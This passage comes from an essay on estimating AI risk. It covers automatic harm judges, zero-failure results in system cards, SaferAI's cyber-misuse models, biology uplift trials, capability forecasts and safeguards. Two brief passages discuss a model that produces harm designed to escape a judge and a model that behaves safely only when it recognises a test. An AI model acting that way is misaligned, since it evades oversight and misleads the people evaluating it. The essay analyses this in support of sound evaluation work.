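Nobody can read millions of answers, so an automatic judge usually decides which ones are harmful. If it catches a share *s* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured failure rate is

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where *p* is the true rate. For rare failures, false alarms can swamp everything else. With a true rate of one in a million and one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers, the measured rate is about 100 times too high. People can correct this by reading the flagged answers, since there are few of them.

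Missed harms are harder to correct because they are among the answers that nobody reads. If the judge misses half of them at random, the estimate is half what it should be, a small error when the uncertainty is a factor of ten. But a judge may miss a whole type of harm, such as bad advice that sounds expert, and the measured rate for that type will then be close to zero however large the sample is. Angell and colleagues add that a capable model with bad aims could produce harm designed to escape detection.

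The judge's threshold for harm also matters. In the toxic-story experiment, lowering it from 5 to 3 on the judge's scale raised the true probability almost sevenfold, which is more than most of the differences between estimators. Testers can measure a judge's miss rate by giving it answers that experts have labelled as harmful, including subtle ones. They should also read a random selection of the answers it passed, although a small selection is unlikely to contain a rare failure.

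### Zero failures in a system card

Developers publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. According to Jones and colleagues, who cite documents from OpenAI and Anthropic among others, a test usually flags a risk if any answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that gives no such answers during the test therefore appears to pass.

The failure rate that a test with no failures can rule out depends on how the developer sampled the answers, and reports can easily omit those details. Suppose a system card reports no failures in 1,000 answers. If each answer was to a different query, drawn at random from the relevant kind of use, the failure rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That still allows up to 3 million failures in a billion queries. If the developer instead drew ten answers to each of 100 queries, and failures come from a few queries that nearly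 always fail, the test amounts to only 100 draws and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent.

Recognition of tests weakens the conclusion further. If the model recognises a share *r* of the *N* tests and always behaves well in those, the limit becomes

$$\frac{3}{N(1-r)}$$

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 different test queries, but it recognizes 90 percent of them as tests and always behaves safely when it does. Only about 100 queries then provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers in those cases is about 3 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent of the queries, the limit rises to about 30 percent, which rules out very little. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers would double each of these limits.

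A small test that finds no failures can still be useful for comparing models or ruling out very frequent failures. To support claims about rare failures, a system card would need to include the number of different queries, the number of answers to each, the source of the queries, and how many known harmful answers the judge missed. The highest elicitation probability among the queries would be more informative than the absence of observed failures. If the worst of 1,000 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10 million attempts, the developer has far more room for error than if it does so once in 50, although sampling a single answer to each query would most likely show no failures in either case.

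## Models of the harm AI could do

A failure rate doesn't show how much harm a failure causes. If an AI model helps a criminal once in a million queries, the result could be one stolen password or a regional blackout. To estimate the harm, analysts need something like the reactor programs, with a list of scenarios and a calculation of how much harm AI's capabilities could cause people.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is one of the most detailed public attempts to model the harm AI could do. It presents nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. The lead author and several co-authors worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that wants AI developers to assess risk as the nuclear industry does.

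### Four factors and two benchmarks

Each model covers one type of attacker, target and attack, and multiplies four factors:

**expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every one, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five steps with a 50 percent chance each, it succeeds 3 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 percent, it succeeds 8 percent of the time. If there are also 50 percent more attackers and each makes 20 percent more attempts, the expected harm is 4.5 times as large, even though no single input has risen by more than 50 percent.

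They first estimated each factor without AI, mostly from crime data for the preceding two or three years. To estimate the uplift, they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses about 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts estimated the value of each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

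One of the models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which attackers lock a company's files until it pays. For this model, nine of the 43 human experts invited each gave 50 best guesses, with a range for each, then discussed and revised their answers. This was too slow and costly to repeat for the other eight models, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts for those, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

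The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values.

### Higher harm in seven of the nine

The table shows how expected harm changed when attackers had full use of the best AI of autumn 2025.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected harm |
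|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small companies, regional banks | Redirecting payments through fake emails | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Stealing data with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium companies | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Banks and online companies | Overloading their systems | Higher |
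| Group of about ten | Small company | Ransomware | Higher |
| Group of about ten | Large company | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state hackers | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons and aerospace company | Espionage | Lower |

When Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks, the estimates were significantly higher again.

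The two falls are at least partly an artefact. The simulated experts did argue that AI of that date could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the data for the case without AI, and this alone can lower a mean. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution with this mean:

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

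Suppose the most likely damage from an attack without AI is $5 million, in a range from $1 million to $50 million. The mean is $11.8 million. A simulated expert then estimates the damage with AI, raising the most likely value to $6 million but giving a range of $3 million to $12 million. The mean falls to $6.5 million. Because the new range leaves out damage above $12 million, AI appears to cut the mean harm nearly in half, even though the expert estimated that it makes the typical attack worse.

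The simulated experts also gave lower totals than the human ones. In the ransomware model that both groups estimated, the humans' increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, with an average difference of 6 percent or less. They disagreed about quantities, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The formula has three quantities, and if all three were 70 percent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of

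$$\frac{1}{0.3^3} \approx 37$$

Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed widely, and one gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure. But eight of the nine results used the method that gave the lower answer in the only direct comparison. Murray and colleagues accept that these totals may be systematically too low, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

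### What the spread of results describes

For each scenario, the simulation produces a distribution of harm that shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly harm. The distribution looks like the exceedance curves of a reactor study, but unlike them, it doesn't show how much worse than average a bad year could be.

Suppose everyone agrees that an attack succeeds once in a hundred years and does $10 billion of damage. The average loss is $100 million a year, and since nobody disputes that figure, the simulation would show a single spike at $100 million with no tail. A true exceedance curve would show a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 billion. SOARCA, the NRC's reactor study, left out bad weather in much the same way by averaging over the weather trials.

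Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect damage per attack to have a fat tail and recommend modelling that tail separately, because experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when asked for an average. The researchers' fitted distributions also have a fixed maximum. If no expert considered a $10 billion attack when giving a highest plausible average, taking more random draws will not capture its effect.

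### Whether nine scenarios can stand for the tail

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say that models used to help decide whether to release an AI system must cover scenarios that represent a large enough part of the total risk.

The team sorted attackers into five levels of ability and targets into four groups, then combined the resulting 20 pairs with types of attack. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They dropped those they considered unrealistic, those where they expected AI to make little difference, and near-duplicates.

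The nine that remained cover five of the 20 pairs. Six of the nine are attacks on companies and organisations with money or valuable data. None is an attack on transport or the emergency services, although these were one of the four groups of targets.

This is a sensible way to choose examples of ordinary cybercrime, but favoring common attacks tends to exclude rare, severe ones, much as screening by frequency does with reactor accidents. The team also dropped attacks where they expected AI to help little, so "seven of nine" isn't an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

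Even the most destructive of the nine modeled attacks is limited by design. In it, attackers cut off power to about a million of a large electricity company's seven to nine million customers. They want to cause billions of dollars of losses, but not so much damage that the victim's government would certainly retaliate. None of the nine models covers an attacker who doesn't care about retaliation or misjudges it. The models also leave out deaths, because they measure harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues say their method can't handle an entirely new kind of attack, because there is no earlier rate to start from.

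Separate models can also miss harm that comes from many attacks succeeding together. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, one succeeds each year on average, and the chance of ten or more successes in a year is below one in ten million. Now suppose that in one year out of a hundred, someone finds a flaw in software that every target uses and all 100 attempts succeed, while none succeed in other years. The average is still one a year, so the formula gives the same expected harm. AI might be better at finding such flaws, so this omission could matter a good deal.

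Adding a tenth or twentieth common crime would improve the estimate of total harm but would improve the estimate of worst-case harm very little. Adding a few scenarios chosen for their severity would improve the worst-case estimate more, even if nobody could give them a credible probability.

### A benchmark score as a dose

The curve linking score to harm serves the same purpose as a dose-response model in a reactor study, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Radiation researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people who received known doses. No one has comparable records of attackers using AI of known ability, so the whole curve comes from expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says the field still needs validated links between laboratory tests and real harm, and better methods for tail risk.

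The model's measure of AI capability is also doubtful. The largest rise in the table is for fake emails, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's skill at writing personal messages and researching victims. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the estimate of how well an AI can deceive victims is based on how well it solves hacking puzzles.

Turning a score into a point on the curve loses information too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues treated these as the 20 easiest and rounded down to the nearest task that the experts had considered. This was the 19th task for the simulated experts but the 11th for the human experts, who had considered only five tasks. The fastest human team had solved the 11th task in 11 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for the 19th.

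On BountyBench, the best AI system had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st among 47 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the procedure treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This may be a fair summary of its average ability, but an attacker may need only one serious flaw, and the system had found the flaw ranked 41st. However, the system had three tries at each task, which makes it look slightly more capable than it is.

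#### When the score reaches its ceiling

A benchmark can't measure any improvement after an AI has solved every task. An AI that barely solves the hardest puzzle gets the same estimate of harm as one that solves it in a minute and can run as a thousand copies. A radiation badge that reads no higher than 1 sievert would have the same defect, because it would show the same dose for everyone above that limit, including people who had received a fatal dose.

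From then on, the estimate stays the same while the ability it is meant to track keeps growing. Repeating the simulation doesn't reveal the error, because it gives the same answer every time. The analyst can still use the estimate as a lower limit for what AI could add, provided the rest of the curve is right.

Analysts can switch to a harder benchmark, but experts then have to estimate every factor again, which takes weeks or months. Testing a few older AI models on both benchmarks would let analysts link the two scales instead of starting over. Murray and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that AI had not yet solved, but this only delays the need for harder ones.

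### Capability data from 2025

The benchmark scores were already becoming outdated when the risk models were published. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20 percent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, solved 55 percent of a slightly smaller set of tasks. The BountyBench figure came from an older system because nobody had added newer ones to the public ranking. Murray and colleagues thought this probably made their estimate for current AI too low.

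By late 2026, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. The case of an AI that solves every task, hypothetical in December 2025, is now probably a better guide than the column for "current" AI.

Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than earlier models that Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Seven months is a long time in this field, where scores on the Cybench benchmark rose from 20 to 55 percent in about that time.

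SaferAI's models might not reflect much of that jump. BountyBench can test an AI on detecting flaws, exploiting them or repairing them. Murray and colleagues used the detection results because they considered detection the hardest and most relevant task. If AIs improve at exploitation first, a risk model based on detection scores will lag behind their actual abilities. A single score for "hacking ability" would hide the difference between the two skills.

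Updating only part of the calculation can also make the estimate too high. The starting loss figures describe a time when AI hardly helped attackers. Suppose an attack used to cost its victims $100 million a year, and AI will eventually triple that to $300 million. If AI has already raised losses to $200 million, an analyst who triples the new figure gets $600 million, twice the right answer. The old loss data are correct here, as long as the uplift is measured from the same starting point.

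### A laboratory trial with the AI of mid-2025

Researchers can measure some parts of such a chain instead of relying on experts' guesses. They can give some people access to AI, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to find out whether AI could help beginners make a virus from its genetic sequence.

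Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters turned off. Participants worked without supervision for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main test was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus commonly used in research.

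Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial provides little evidence about this outcome. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

On the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

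#### How old the result was when it appeared

The trial ended in August 2025, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were out by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Four new leading models had already come out during the trial, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group whose staff helped run it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year.

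METR proposes running a trial about every six months, with benchmarks to fill the gaps. If publication takes another six months, as it did here, the latest published result would describe AI that was six to twelve months old. That is still much better than citing a single trial for years.

The age of this trial seems to matter. Fifteen months after it ended, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis with the research institute RAND. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which required computer work rather than manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used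 both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

Many people seem to have failed because they started with a bad plan, not because of their work at the bench. Of the 29 who started with a correct plan, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent, compared with 12 out of 56 overall. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and 41 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, twice as many. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

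### Other trials and what they measure

Two trials of equally old AI can give different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. The AI models were of much the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, though the laboratory trial measured success at laboratory work rather than accuracy on questions.

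An analyst who put 4.16 into a model of biological attacks would therefore overstate how much AI of that date helped people with laboratory work. But even on computer-based tasks, AI may be able to help more than the figure suggests, because the AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Uplift could grow without any new AI model if people learned to use the existing ones well.

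*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a newer trial, led by a team at Amazon. People with only basic scientific training planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The trial confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological attacks. This is reassuring about the other three, but only for the models tested, for people with that level of training and for planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at designing pieces of DNA and at laboratory automation.

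These trials mostly involve beginners, but the worst biological attack might come from a trained team. METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it is difficult to define success at something nobody has done before.

#### From uplift to outbreaks

Even a perfect trial would not measure harm, because harm also depends on whether someone attempts an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to link trial results to harm, and they predicted that human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

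A response that is much smaller than the dose can make sense. If beginners whom AI could help account for a quarter of the original risk, and their part grows fivefold, the total becomes

$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$$

times what it was. But this concerns the number of outbreaks, not their size. If AI also helped someone to choose or make a more dangerous virus, the harm could grow faster than the number of outbreaks.

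### Forecasts that change within months

An estimate of future harm also depends on when AI will be able to do certain things, and forecasts of those dates change. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given only even odds of this happening before 2029.

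A two-year shift in when AI reaches some level of ability can matter more for the tail than for the total. Suppose an analysis covering 2027 to 2029 assumes AI-enabled harm of $10 billion a year until AI reaches that level, and $50 billion a year afterwards.

| AI reaches that level | Total harm, 2027–2029 | Worst year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Start of 2028 | $110 billion | $50 billion |

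If the study had covered ten years, the worst year would have been the same in both cases. Here the later date puts the harmful years outside the study period. Using the whole range of forecasts instead of one date would have avoided this. Even a 10 percent chance of early arrival puts the $50 billion year in the tail from the beginning.

The new forecast could also be wrong. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and past forecasts in this field have been too high. Before the laboratory trial reported its results, experts and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, predicting that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would finish the three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

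### Why an update on capability alone can overstate harm

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a general reason for such errors in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If both claims are right, rising scores on benchmarks like Cybench, whose tasks have checkable answers, will overstate the rise in harm.

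The ransomware experts similarly said that newcomers need money and a reputation more than technical skill to join an established ransomware group. One group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI doesn't supply either money or a reputation. More attacks also attract more attention from the police. In SaferAI's nine models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of the change in harm.

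The argument that slow adoption limits harm works better for average harm than for worst-case harm. Average harm depends on how quickly most attackers adopt AI, but the worst case may depend on the first few, who don't need an organisation's approval. Slow adoption can also increase harm, because the organisations under attack may be slow to adopt defences. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models because attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders. This omission is reasonable for the first months after a new AI ability appears, but it will overstate the harm once defenders catch up. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so they don't treat slow change as a reason to do nothing.

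#### Safeguards

The nine models also assume that attackers can use everything an AI is capable of. Developers try to prevent this with filters and refusals, and Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets through. Suppose an attack causes $10 million of harm a year without AI and $30 million with it. If safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers from using the AI, they remove 90 percent of the extra $20 million, and the total falls to $12 million a year.

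Attackers who meet a refusal can try another model, however, including one that they can download and modify. If the other model is weaker and adds only half as much harm, and everyone who was refused switches to it, the total is

$$10 + 20 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 21$$

million dollars. The safeguards then prevent about half as much harm as the first calculation suggested, and they prevent less as the weaker model improves.

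It is uncertain how many attackers real safeguards stop. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models of 2025, but developers have added protections since then. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Anthropic stopped several scientists in 2026 from using its models for work that could have contributed to biological weapons. This is evidence that safeguards catch some people, but it doesn't show how many got through. Estimates of harm for 2026 may be too high if they assume the safeguards of 2025, and too low if they rely on that year's benchmark scores.
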